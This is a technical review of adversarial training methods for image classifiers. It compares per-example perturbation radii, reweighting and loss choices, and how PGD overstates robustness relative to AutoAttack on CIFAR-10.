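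It is unclear whether the radii need to differ between images. SDWPB does as well as MWPB without using a radius below 8, so the smaller radii for misclassified images contribute little. Fakorede and colleagues did not run the obvious control, a uniform radius of 11 or 12 after the same gentle start. The nearest substitute is in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), where uniform radii of 8.8 and 9.6 marginally improved robustness for standard adversarial training but gave no similar gain for TRADES.

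MWPB raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack from 53.06% to 54.38% on the same wide network. But accuracy was already 53.76% with α at 0.1, so more than half of the improvement came with nearly uniform radii. On SVHN, the TRADES version gained 3.7 points with α at only 0.15, which keeps the radii between 6.9 and 9.3. The training schedule probably accounts for much of that gain too.

The theoretical argument for these formulas is weaker than the results. Fakorede and colleagues state that, at equal radius, an image with a higher clean loss suffers a larger increase in loss, so secure images need a larger radius for the same increase. This holds in the running example, where the loss rises by 0.72 for the vulnerable image and 0.17 for the secure one, but it can fail when the slopes differ. An image with the curve 0.02r − 0.1 has a higher clean loss than the vulnerable image (0.64 against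 0.31), but its loss rises by only 0.08 at radius 8.

Moderate-margin adversarial training (MMAT) uses distances instead of probabilities. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, estimate each distance with DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary as flat near the image, steps towards the nearest part of it, and repeats until the answer changes. They measure these distances on a network already trained at radius 8, then sort the correctly classified images into the nearest 40% (A), the next 30% (B) and the farthest 30% (C):

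$$\varepsilon_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if misclassified} \\ \max_{A} d & \text{if } i \in A \\ \operatorname{mean}_{B} d & \text{if } i \in B \\ \min_{C} d & \text{if } i \in C \end{cases}$$

The experiments use perturbations of 5, 10 and 15 for the three groups, so secure images get stronger perturbations, which can go far beyond the test radius. By the estimated distances, every image in group A reaches or crosses its boundary, and those that start closest to it end up farthest past it. Images in group C stop at the boundary or short of it. To save time, the experiments sort images by their largest logit rather than by estimated distance, with cut-offs at 2 and 6. Larger logits go with larger distances on average, but they also depend on the scale of the network's scores.

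On a ResNet-18, MMAT reached 48.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.32% on clean images, compared with 47.67% and 83.50% for standard training. MMAT also adds a loss term that pushes down the strongest wrong class, and it trains the network to imitate, on clean images, the logits of a teacher trained at radius 6. When Liang and colleagues used a uniform radius and kept the rest of the method, robustness fell. But that radius was the standard 8, while the groups' radii average 9.5 if the 40/30/30 split holds, so some of the difference may come from stronger attacks overall.

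### Budgets by confidence rank

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues work with *fast adversarial training*, which takes a single gradient step per image. It is cheap but prone to *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden collapse in which the network resists the one-step attack and almost nothing else. Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), ranks the 128 images in a batch by the probability the network gives the true class:

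$$\varepsilon_i = 8 + 2\big[\tanh(r_i - 8) - \tanh(120 - r_i)\big]$$

Because tanh climbs from −1 to 1 within a few ranks, about eight images at one end of the ranking get a radius near 4, about eight at the other end get nearly 12, and the rest keep 8. The stated aim is to give a larger radius to images the model is confident about. This requires ranking images from least to most confident, but the paper describes the opposite order, which would give those images a smaller radius.

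Before designing the rule, Zhao and colleagues changed the radius for one confidence group at a time. Raising it to 16 for the least confident quarter of each batch made catastrophic overfitting more likely, but raising it for the most confident quarter did not. In a finer test with 32 groups, lowering the radius to 4 for the four least confident images raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, PGD accuracy by 0.47 and C&W accuracy by 0.41. Raising it to 12 for confident groups slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. These experiments isolate the effect of the radius better than any others in this literature, but they cover only one-step training and don't include AutoAttack results.

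The complete DDG method improves accuracy much less under AutoAttack than under PGD. On a ResNet-18, TDAT, the fast method that DDG builds on, reached 56.36% accuracy under PGD-10 and 48.06% under AutoAttack, while DDG reached 60.44% and 48.08%. Two other fast methods in the same comparison scored higher than DDG under AutoAttack, at 48.60% and 48.94%.

DDG kept most of that PGD gain without the radius rule, scoring 59.54%. DDG also alters the target whenever an attack succeeds, raising the value for the true class and lowering it for the wrong class the network predicted. Removing this change lowered PGD-10 accuracy to 58.21% but raised C&W accuracy from 49.86% to 50.87%, so the altered targets account for part of the gap between PGD and C&W accuracy. The radius rule by itself added about one percentage point of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of C&W accuracy.

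### Radius 16 with altered targets

Oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT) uses the same radius for all images but changes what the network learns from them. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) wanted robustness at radius 16 on CIFAR-10. At that radius, some perturbed images still look unchanged to a person, while others partly resemble another class. In their illustration, an attacked frog begins to look like a deer, yet standard training still labels it a frog.

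The shared radius follows a schedule over T epochs:

$$\varepsilon = \max\big(4,\; 16\cdot \text{epoch}/T\big)$$

Up to radius 12, OA-AT uses a TRADES-like loss. Above 12, it alternates between two kinds of training step. One runs PGD at a reference radius of at least 16, giving a perturbation δ̂, and then clips this to the current radius to get δ. The network's prediction at x + δ has to match a blend:

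$$t = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x+\hat\delta)$$

If the network's prediction changes under the larger attack, the target shifts partway towards the new prediction. The other kind of step keeps the prediction on the clean image as its target, but penalises changes to the image's appearance when generating the attack. It measures these changes with LPIPS, a distance that is computed from a network's internal activations and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

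The blend treats vulnerable and secure images more alike than one might expect. With α at 0.8 and a reference radius of 16, the target for the true class drops from 0.73 to 0.60 for the vulnerable image and from 0.95 to 0.85 for the secure image.

Simply raising the radius for every image works badly. When Addepalli and colleagues trained TRADES at radius 16 instead of 8, clean accuracy fell from 80.53% to 75.30%, and AutoAttack accuracy at test radius 8 fell from 49.42% to 35.12%. A ResNet-18 trained with OA-AT avoided these drops, reaching 80.24% clean accuracy, 50.88% under AutoAttack at radius 8 and 22.05% at radius 16. The strongest baseline, which combines TRADES with small adversarial changes to the network's weights, reached 80.47%, 49.87% and 19.23% on the same three measures.

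The ablations used GAMA, a strong gradient attack that gives scores close to AutoAttack's at radius 8:

| Version of OA-AT | Clean | GAMA, radius 8 | GAMA, radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| Without blended targets | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% |
| Without LPIPS | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |

Blended targets raise clean accuracy by almost a point and accuracy at radius 8 by 0.8 points, but lower accuracy at radius 16 by 0.9 points. This is expected, since the method lets the network change its answer under large perturbations. Even without both components, OA-AT slightly exceeds the baseline's 50.06% at radius 8, although its clean accuracy is lower. Training at twice the test radius can therefore give good robustness at the test radius, at least when the radius rises gradually.

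### Attacking a quarter of each batch

The opposite policy appears in Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*. (This is a different Ye from the one who developed margin-based interpolation.) To save computation, they attack only a quarter of each batch, at radius 8, and draw those images at random with probabilities that favour small score differences:

$$P(i) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|m(x_i)| + \epsilon}$$

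Here ϵ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The vulnerable image, with a clean score difference of −1, is about three times as likely to be drawn as the secure one at −3. Because the rule uses the absolute value, an image that the network gets badly wrong, with a score difference of 3, is as unlikely to be drawn as the secure image. Images near the boundary, on either side, are therefore the most likely to be drawn, and no radius exceeds the test radius.

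Selecting an image for attack also changes its weight in the loss, which is the average adversarial loss over the attacked images plus λ times the average clean loss over the whole batch. If λ is 1, an attacked image has five times the total weight of an unattacked one.

| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| All images attacked | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Random quarter attacked | 71.28% | 30.23% |
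| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

The ten-point lead over random selection is weaker support for concentrating on the boundary than it looks, because the baselines are suspicious. Pang and colleagues' fully attacked ResNet-18 scored over 15 points higher under PGD-10, and, strangely, leaving three quarters of the images unattacked lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Ye, Wang and Bhandare list AutoAttack among their tests but report no results for it. Training time fell by 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes, which is a smaller saving than they describe.

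The table below applies all these rules to the running example, with MMAT's groups assigned by distance. The last column shows the change in AutoAttack accuracy at radius 8 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, relative to each paper's own baseline.

| Method | Vulnerable: radius | Secure: radius | Largest radius | AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWPB | 10.5 | 13.5 | about 14 | +2.0 |
| SDWPB | 9.8 | 11.9 | about 14.5 | +2.1 |
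| MMAT | 5 | 15 | 15 | +0.8 |
| DDG | 4 or 8 | 8 or 12 | 12 | 0.0 |
| OA-AT | 16 | 16 | 16 | +1.0 |
| Margin-based selection | 8, often | 8, less often | 8 | not reported |

### Do vulnerable images lose their labels?

On CIFAR-10, perturbations of radius 8 probably rarely change an image's true class. Addepalli and colleagues consider perturbations of that size invisible, which seems to conflict with Balaji and colleagues' example of a bird image that has deer images within radius 8. Both findings rely on selected images. For SVHN, Addepalli and colleagues consider perturbations invisible only up to radius 4, so the standard radius is more doubtful there.

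They also suggest a way to judge an image without using the network's decision boundary. High-contrast images tended to keep their apparent class at large perturbation radii, while low-contrast images lost theirs at smaller ones. They used contrast only to analyse results, but setting the radius by contrast would avoid confusing ambiguous images with ones the network has not yet learned.

An adversarial perturbation can make an example's label less accurate without making it wrong. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats the true label as a set of probabilities over the classes. An attack shifts these probabilities while the assigned label stays the same, and the mismatch acts as noise in the training data. The analysis begins with perturbations computed on a perfect classifier, so it explains how the noise arises but not how much of it a real attack adds.

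Poor images do collect near the boundary. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that lower-quality examples tend to need smaller perturbations to change the network's answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, then tested what such images contribute. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training, and removed 10,000 from one end or the other:

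| Images removed | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on the hardest images raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. A network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when it trained on them but scored about 0% when it did not, which suggests that it had memorised them. Giving those images random labels left robust accuracy on the test set roughly unchanged. Removing hard images helped most when about 20% of the data was removed, and helped less at smaller training radii.

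These results support weaker attacks on the hardest images, many of which the network misclassifies before any attack. They provide much less evidence about correctly classified images near the boundary. In a small test of those images, MMAT set the nearest group's radius to 3, 5 and 7. PGD-20 accuracy was 55.16%, 55.58% and 55.69%, and clean accuracy was 85.15%, 85.32% and 84.77%. Reducing the radius from 7 to 5 raised clean accuracy by 0.55 points and lowered PGD-20 accuracy by only 0.11, but reducing it further to 3 lowered both. SDWPB's results also suggest that near-boundary images don't need a radius below 8.

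The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Even margin-based selection, which favours vulnerable images the most, avoids badly misclassified ones. The camps mainly disagree about correctly classified images near the boundary, where the evidence for weaker attacks is mostly about clean accuracy.

One reason to attack vulnerable images harder is to make robustness fairer between classes. Suppose one class sits at 0 on a line and another at 12. Perturbation radii of 4 for both allow any boundary between 4 and 8. Raising the first class's radius to 8 forces the boundary to 8, which gives the first class more distance and the second less. *DAFA* (2024) gives harder classes larger radii to use this effect. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) recommends the opposite, with weaker perturbations for classes that are easy to attack, so that their examples are not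 moved too far to learn. A rule that helps the worst class may not raise average robustness, and vice versa.

### Separating radius from weight

Changing an image's radius also changes how strongly the image affects training. With two classes and cross-entropy, its contribution to the gradient is:

$$w_i\,\big(1 - p_y(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta m(x_i+\delta_i)$$

At radius 8, the factor 1 − p_y is 0.65 for the vulnerable image and 0.20 for the secure one, a ratio of 3.3. MWPB's radii raise the factors to 0.75 and 0.43, which cuts the ratio to 1.8. Leaving both radii at 8 and giving the secure image 1.9 times the weight would produce the same ratio, but MWPB lowers the secure image's score difference at a point 13.5 units away, much closer to its boundary.

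Liu and colleagues tried making hard images count for less in fast adversarial training, which works in the same direction. Their reweighting would bring the ratio down to 1.4, and it improved AutoAttack accuracy with the radius fixed. GAIRAT shifts weight the other way, towards images that PGD fools quickly, and much of its apparent robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. Some of MWPB's gain could therefore come from reweighting. Testing this would require varying the radii while adjusting the weights to keep each image's influence constant, which none of these papers does.

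Changing the target may be more effective than changing the weight. In the same fast-training comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced the true label with a mixture of that label and a running average of the network's own predictions under attack. AutoAttack accuracy reached 51.17%, five points higher than with reweighting. On hard images, these averages are much easier to fit than the true labels. But the mixture softens the targets of all images, so the gain may not come only from the hard ones. Lee and colleagues softened only the labels of the hardest images, which improved robustness about as much as removing those images did and reduced clean accuracy less. When they softened the labels of easy images instead, robustness fell.

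## How the methods fare under AutoAttack

Most robustness scores for per-example methods come from their own developers, who used different networks, settings and attacks. In the supplement to *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-5 with each of five methods, using all the CIFAR-10 labels, and ran AutoAttack on each trained network.

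| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 93.31% | 66.11% | 16.76% | 49.35 |
| MMA | 87.40% | 54.50% | 42.36% | 12.14 |
| TRADES | 82.59% | 55.50% | 50.63% | 4.87 |
| TRADES with FAT | 84.23% | 55.21% | 50.70% | 4.51 |
| TRADES with interpolation | 84.65% | 56.86% | 50.99% | 5.87 |

CAT has the highest accuracy under PGD-20 and the lowest under AutoAttack. Its network classifies at least 49% of the test images correctly under PGD-20 but not under AutoAttack. MMA's accuracy drops much less, but still ends up eight points below that of TRADES.

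The three networks that use TRADES are within 0.4 points of each other under AutoAttack. Adding interpolation to TRADES raises clean accuracy by 2.06 points, accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.36 and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.36. Ye and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which is fair for clean accuracy but not for AutoAttack. They don't report how much the results in this table vary between runs. In their tests with few labels, on the same architecture, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was usually between 0.05 and 0.25 points, so a gap of 0.36 between two single runs could be chance.

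DAAT is missing from the table because its code is unavailable. For a separate comparison on a ResNet-18, they copied the scores for DAAT and TRADES from the DAAT paper and trained only their own method:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (copied) | 81.98% | 53.70% | 49.22% |
| TRADES with DAAT (copied) | 83.55% | 54.57% | 49.83% |
| TRADES with interpolation | 83.44% | 56.71% | 49.92% |

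Interpolation leads DAAT by more than two points under PGD-20 but by only 0.09 points under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues changed robust accuracy by more than seven points just by adjusting weight decay, so scores from two different training setups can't show which method is better.

### What else differs between the methods

The five networks in the first table differ in many ways besides the crossing margin. For example, CAT also softens its labels. The CAT code came from a third party's repository, and Ye and colleagues don't state which version of the loss they used. It was probably the cross-entropy version, because CAT's clean accuracy is close to the 93.48% that Cheng and colleagues reported for that version.

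MMA minimises cross-entropy on clean images and on points near the boundary, whereas TRADES penalises any change in the prediction. FAT and interpolation were both added to TRADES, so their good AutoAttack scores may come mostly from the TRADES loss. Interpolation was also the only method to use the CURIOUS schedule, which raises the maximum radius to 10 for part of training. Ye and colleagues don't report β for these runs, so it is unclear how much of the penalty came from full-strength perturbations.

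The fairest comparison in the table is between TRADES and TRADES with FAT, because they differ mainly in when the attack stops. Their AutoAttack accuracies are 0.07 points apart.

### Scores from other groups

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports AutoAttack results for several of these methods, averaged over three training runs each. The table combines these averages with scores from other groups that tested methods they had not developed. The smaller network is a ResNet-18 or PreAct ResNet-18, except for DyART, which uses a VGG-16. The wide network is a WideResNet-34-10, except in Croce and Hein's test of MMA, which used a WideResNet-28-4.

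| Method | Tested by | Smaller network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, radius 8 | Kanai and colleagues | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| Standard, radius 8 | Pang and colleagues | 48.51% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | Kanai and colleagues | 48.8% | 52.9% |
| TRADES | Croce and Hein | – | 53.08% |
| FAT's stopping rule, without TRADES | Pang and colleagues | 46.6% | 50.19% |
| MMA | Kanai and colleagues | 37.2% | 43.1% |
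| MMA | Croce and Hein | – | 41.44% |
| DyART | Brooks and colleagues | 33.24% | – |

Three groups report similarly low scores for MMA, between 41% and 43% on wide networks. The one group that trained both methods found MMA about nine points below standard adversarial training. FAT loses about two points when it isn't combined with TRADES, so the tie in the first table doesn't hold for every loss function.

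CAT's 16.76% is less certain, because neither Kanai and colleagues nor Croce and Hein tested it. However, Croce and Hein found similar drops in five other CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies of 90% to 93%. Their reported robust accuracies were 57% to 69%, and AutoAttack lowered them to between 27% and 37%.

The organisers of the public ranking RobustBench run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' scores, and also list any lower score that another attack achieves (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*). They exclude networks with random components, with gradients that are generally zero, or with an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks can fail on such networks even when the networks are not robust.

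### Are the training examples too weak?

Ye and colleagues suggest that CAT and MMA do badly because they lack a margin threshold, which may leave their training examples too weak.

A missing threshold can't be the whole explanation, because TRADES has no threshold either and scores 50.63%. TRADES does train at full strength, so weak training examples could still matter, but they should lower accuracy under PGD as well. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, at radii of 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range. Under PGD-20 at radius 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 scored 8.35% and the one trained at 0.2 scored 68.24%. CAT, however, beats TRADES by more than ten points under PGD-20.

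The size of the drop is also hard to explain this way. In experiments by Pang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, weakening the attack on easily fooled images lowered AutoAttack accuracy by two to three points, but CAT is 34 points below TRADES. CAT also doesn't weaken the attack on secure images, whose radii can grow to 8 or slightly more.

Weak training examples more plausibly explain part of MMA's deficit. MMA trains at the boundary or just short of it, and its deficit is much smaller. When Ye and colleagues trained only on interpolated images, raising the margin threshold improved accuracy under AutoAttack. But MMA also perturbs secure images far beyond radius 8, so not all of its examples are weak.

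### Gradient masking and overfitting to PGD

Gradient masking makes PGD fail because the gradients point the wrong way or round to zero. A network that *overfits to PGD* has usable gradients, but it has learned to resist the perturbations PGD produces while others of the same size still fool it. Catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training is an extreme case of such overfitting.

Both problems raise the PGD score above the AutoAttack score, so telling them apart takes further tests, such as running an attack that doesn't use gradients. If that attack succeeds where PGD fails, the problem is probably the gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that in such cases even AutoAttack may overestimate robustness. On one network, accuracy was more than ten points lower under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, than under the gradient attacks. Accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 18.50%,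 and running Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.40%.

Longer attacks with more random starts can show whether PGD stopped too soon. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) compares PGD-20 with PGD+, which takes 40 steps from each of five random starts. For the best checkpoint of a wide network trained with FAT, accuracy fell from 51.24% under PGD-20 to 46.14% under PGD+. With standard training, it fell by less than a point. Gradient masking is still possible when a longer attack doesn't lower accuracy further, because every step may follow the same misleading gradient.

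If gradient-free and longer attacks find little, but a gradient attack with a different goal succeeds, overfitting to PGD becomes more likely. MMA fits this description. These are the scores that Croce and Hein measured for MMA and for the network of Mądry and colleagues:

| Attack | MMA | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 50.12% | 44.75% |
| APGD-DLR, any wrong class | 50.26% | 46.03% |
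| APGD-DLR, each wrong class in turn | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% | 53.10% |

On MMA, changing the loss makes almost no difference and the gradient-free attack does worse. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowers accuracy by another 8.5 points, compared with less than two on the other network. MMA's gradients are therefore usable for attacks, but an untargeted attack often moves toward a class that isn't the easiest to reach. One possible reason is that MMA looks for the boundary only in the direction PGD picks, so it may move the boundary farther away in that direction but leave it close in others.

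Plotting the loss during the attack doesn't settle the question either. Durgule found that the two Fashion-MNIST networks had similar average losses after 20 steps (0.388 and 0.440), and concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The evidence for this is weak because the curves come from attacks at radius 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). The large difference appears only at radius 0.2. Durgule also didn't run AutoAttack, so the study can't show what the curves look like for a network whose robustness PGD overestimates.

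### Why the scale of the logits matters

Multiplying all the logits by a constant a leaves every decision unchanged but alters the gradient that PGD follows. From the gradient that Croce and Hein give for the cross-entropy, one gets:

$$\nabla_x L = a\sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{a z_i}}{\sum_j e^{a z_j}}$$

Each term in the gradient raises one wrong class's score relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so its steps depend on how the weight is divided among the wrong classes. The gradient's overall size doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero.

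Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, the closest wrong class 0.8 and the other eight classes 0:

| Scale a | Total probability of the wrong classes | Share of it on the closest wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.000000002 | almost 100% |

At scale 1, the attack mostly pushes the input toward eight classes that are far from overtaking the true class. At scale 10, it pushes almost entirely toward the class that is about to do so. At scale 100, rounding begins to make the gradient vanish, which is the problem Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to avoid.

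Whether an attacker should raise or lower the scale therefore depends on the network. Croce and Hein studied a network whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. It kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. The running example has only two classes, so the gradient has the same direction at every scale, and changing the scale can weaken the attack only through rounding.

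Another weakness of cross-entropy is that, with more than two classes, the point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. If there are ten classes, and the true class has a probability of 0.30 while the other nine share the rest equally, the classification is correct and the loss is 1.20. If the true class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.50, the classification is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point. The C&W loss avoids this because its maximum is positive whenever a successful perturbation exists.

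This may be part of CAT's problem. Its softened labels train the network to spread some probability over all the wrong classes, which makes it more likely that there are points the network classifies correctly despite a high loss. It would also explain why, in CAT's own tests, changing the loss exposed many more failures than adding steps and restarts did. Per-attack scores for CAT, or a test with rescaled logits, would help check this.

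### GAIRAT and MAIL

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, shows that a method can have a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack without weakening any perturbation. It attacks every image with full PGD at a radius of about 8 and changes only the weights in the loss. An image's weight depends on κ, the number of PGD steps at which the network's answer is still correct, out of K:

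$$w = \tfrac12\Big[1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

GAIRAT then divides the weights by their total over the batch. The reasoning is that adversarial training uses up a network's capacity, so that capacity should be used for images near the boundary. All weights are equal early in training, when κ is not yet informative.

In the running example, suppose there are ten steps of size 2 and λ = 3, the value Kanai and colleagues used. The vulnerable image is still classified correctly at radii 0, 2 and 4, so κ is 3 and its weight is almost 1. The secure image is classified correctly throughout, so κ is 10 and its weight is 0.018. Standard training already gives the vulnerable image 3.3 times as much influence on the score difference. GAIRAT's weights raise that to about 180 times, and almost nothing keeps the secure image from drifting towards the boundary.

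*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that its method, GAIRAT, reached 53.76% accuracy under PGD-20 at the end of training on a WideResNet-32-10, compared with 46.73% for standard training. GAIRAT was also four points more accurate under PGD+. The paper concedes that GAIRAT cannot perform equally well against all existing attacks.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the network and multiplied its logits by 10 before each PGD step. They summarise the result as a drop from 55% to 44%. These are their detailed figures:

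| Method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Rescaling makes PGD less effective against standard training and FAT, but it turns GAIRAT's advantage over standard training into a deficit of about three points. GAIRAT's lower score is valid because rescaling is used only to find the perturbation, and the original network classifies the result. An attack with 200 smaller steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, which again shows that the failure of a longer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

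Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restores vanished gradients, and cite Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein *divided* their network's logits because they were too large, whereas GAIRAT's seem to be too small. On attacked training images, Kanai and colleagues measured an average score difference of −0.26 for GAIRAT and −3.66 for standard training. GAIRAT's difference is far too small to make the softmax round to zero. The table of weights above suggests a better explanation: multiplying the logits by 10 concentrates the attack on the closest wrong class.

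MAIL, short for margin-aware instance reweighting learning, bases the weights on probabilities instead of steps:

$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(-10\,\big[p_y(x') - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x') - 0.5\big]\Big)$$

It is milder than GAIRAT, giving the vulnerable image 3.8 times the weight of the secure one. Kanai and colleagues tested both methods on a PreAct ResNet-18. PGD here runs for 100 steps, and the SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly.

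| Method | Clean | PGD | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| SOVR | 81.9% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 57.7% | 49.4% |

SPSA is normally a weaker attack than PGD, and it is weaker against standard training. But it lowers GAIRAT's accuracy almost 15 points further than PGD does, and MAIL's 6 points further, which suggests gradient masking. MMA shows no sign of this, consistent with Croce and Hein's results. On a WideResNet-34-10, GAIRAT scored 41.8% under AutoAttack and MAIL 43.3%, compared with 51.9% for standard training. Kanai and colleagues also found that accuracy for both tended to fall as they multiplied the logits by larger constants.

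A released GAIRAT network is an apparent exception, scoring about 59% under AutoAttack. The extra pseudo-labeled images used to train it could account for this score, since Croce and Hein measured 59.53% for robust self-training with the same kind of extra data.

### Small leads on the secure images

Kanai and colleagues traced the failures to the secure images. In standard training, the score differences of attacked training images form two groups, one near zero and one well below it. In GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA, they form a single group near zero. Giving the vulnerable images more weight reduced the leads of the secure images without increasing those of the vulnerable ones.

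A small lead in logits doesn't prove that an image is vulnerable, because leads depend on the scale of the logits. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared each lead with the slope of the logits. They count an image as potentially misclassified if:

$$z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k \;<\; \varepsilon\,\Big(\max_k \|\nabla_x z_k\|_1 + \|\nabla_x z_y\|_1\Big)$$

Rescaling the logits changes both sides equally. The slopes come from a single point, so this is only an estimate, but methods with many such test images tended to score poorly under AutoAttack.

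Their own method, SOVR, also concentrates on vulnerable images but changes the form of the loss. For the 40% of each batch closest to or farthest past the boundary, it replaces cross-entropy with a one-versus-rest loss, multiplied by 0.4:

$$L_{\text{OVR}} = -z_y + \sum_k \log\big(1 + e^{z_k}\big)$$

This loss pushes down every wrong class separately. Kanai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where training moves the logits directly, it eventually makes leads twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using it for all images made the average lead 1.87 times as large. AutoAttack accuracy was highest when only part of the batch used this loss, because wider use increased overfitting.

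SOVR lowered PGD accuracy by 1.6 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4 while still attacking every image at radius 8. Its settings were tuned by grid search, which may have helped it slightly, but GAIRAT and SOVR use the same radius and differ by almost 12 points under AutoAttack. The choice of loss can therefore cause or prevent a failure as large as MMA's without any change in perturbation strength.

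### An experiment on the crossing margin alone

An experiment could isolate the effect of the crossing margin by training networks that differ only in that margin. All of them would use ordinary labels, plain cross-entropy on the perturbed images and a constant maximum radius of 8. PGD would attack each image once. If the network still classified the image correctly, the image would keep the full perturbation. Otherwise, bisection would reduce the perturbation until the image reached the chosen crossing margin. The chosen margins would range from zero to the margin that the full attack produces. Dividing each margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, as the DLR loss does, would keep the threshold from changing with the scale of the logits.

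A smaller margin also means a smaller average radius, so each network would need a control that shuffles the same radii among the fooled images. If the control did equally well under AutoAttack, the benefit would come from the average strength and not from matching the strength to each image. Another version could adjust the weights so that each image keeps the influence it has under the full attack. With a standard deviation of about 0.2 points between runs, reliably detecting a 0.3-point difference would take about seven runs per setting.

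In the closest existing experiment, Ye and colleagues varied the threshold and trained only on interpolated images. They kept the loss fixed, but they had no shuffled control and tested a narrow range of thresholds.

A smaller experiment would be enough for CAT. Cheng and colleagues attacked their four VGG-16 versions only with PGD, and running AutoAttack on them would show whether the per-example radii or the softened labels cause the collapse.
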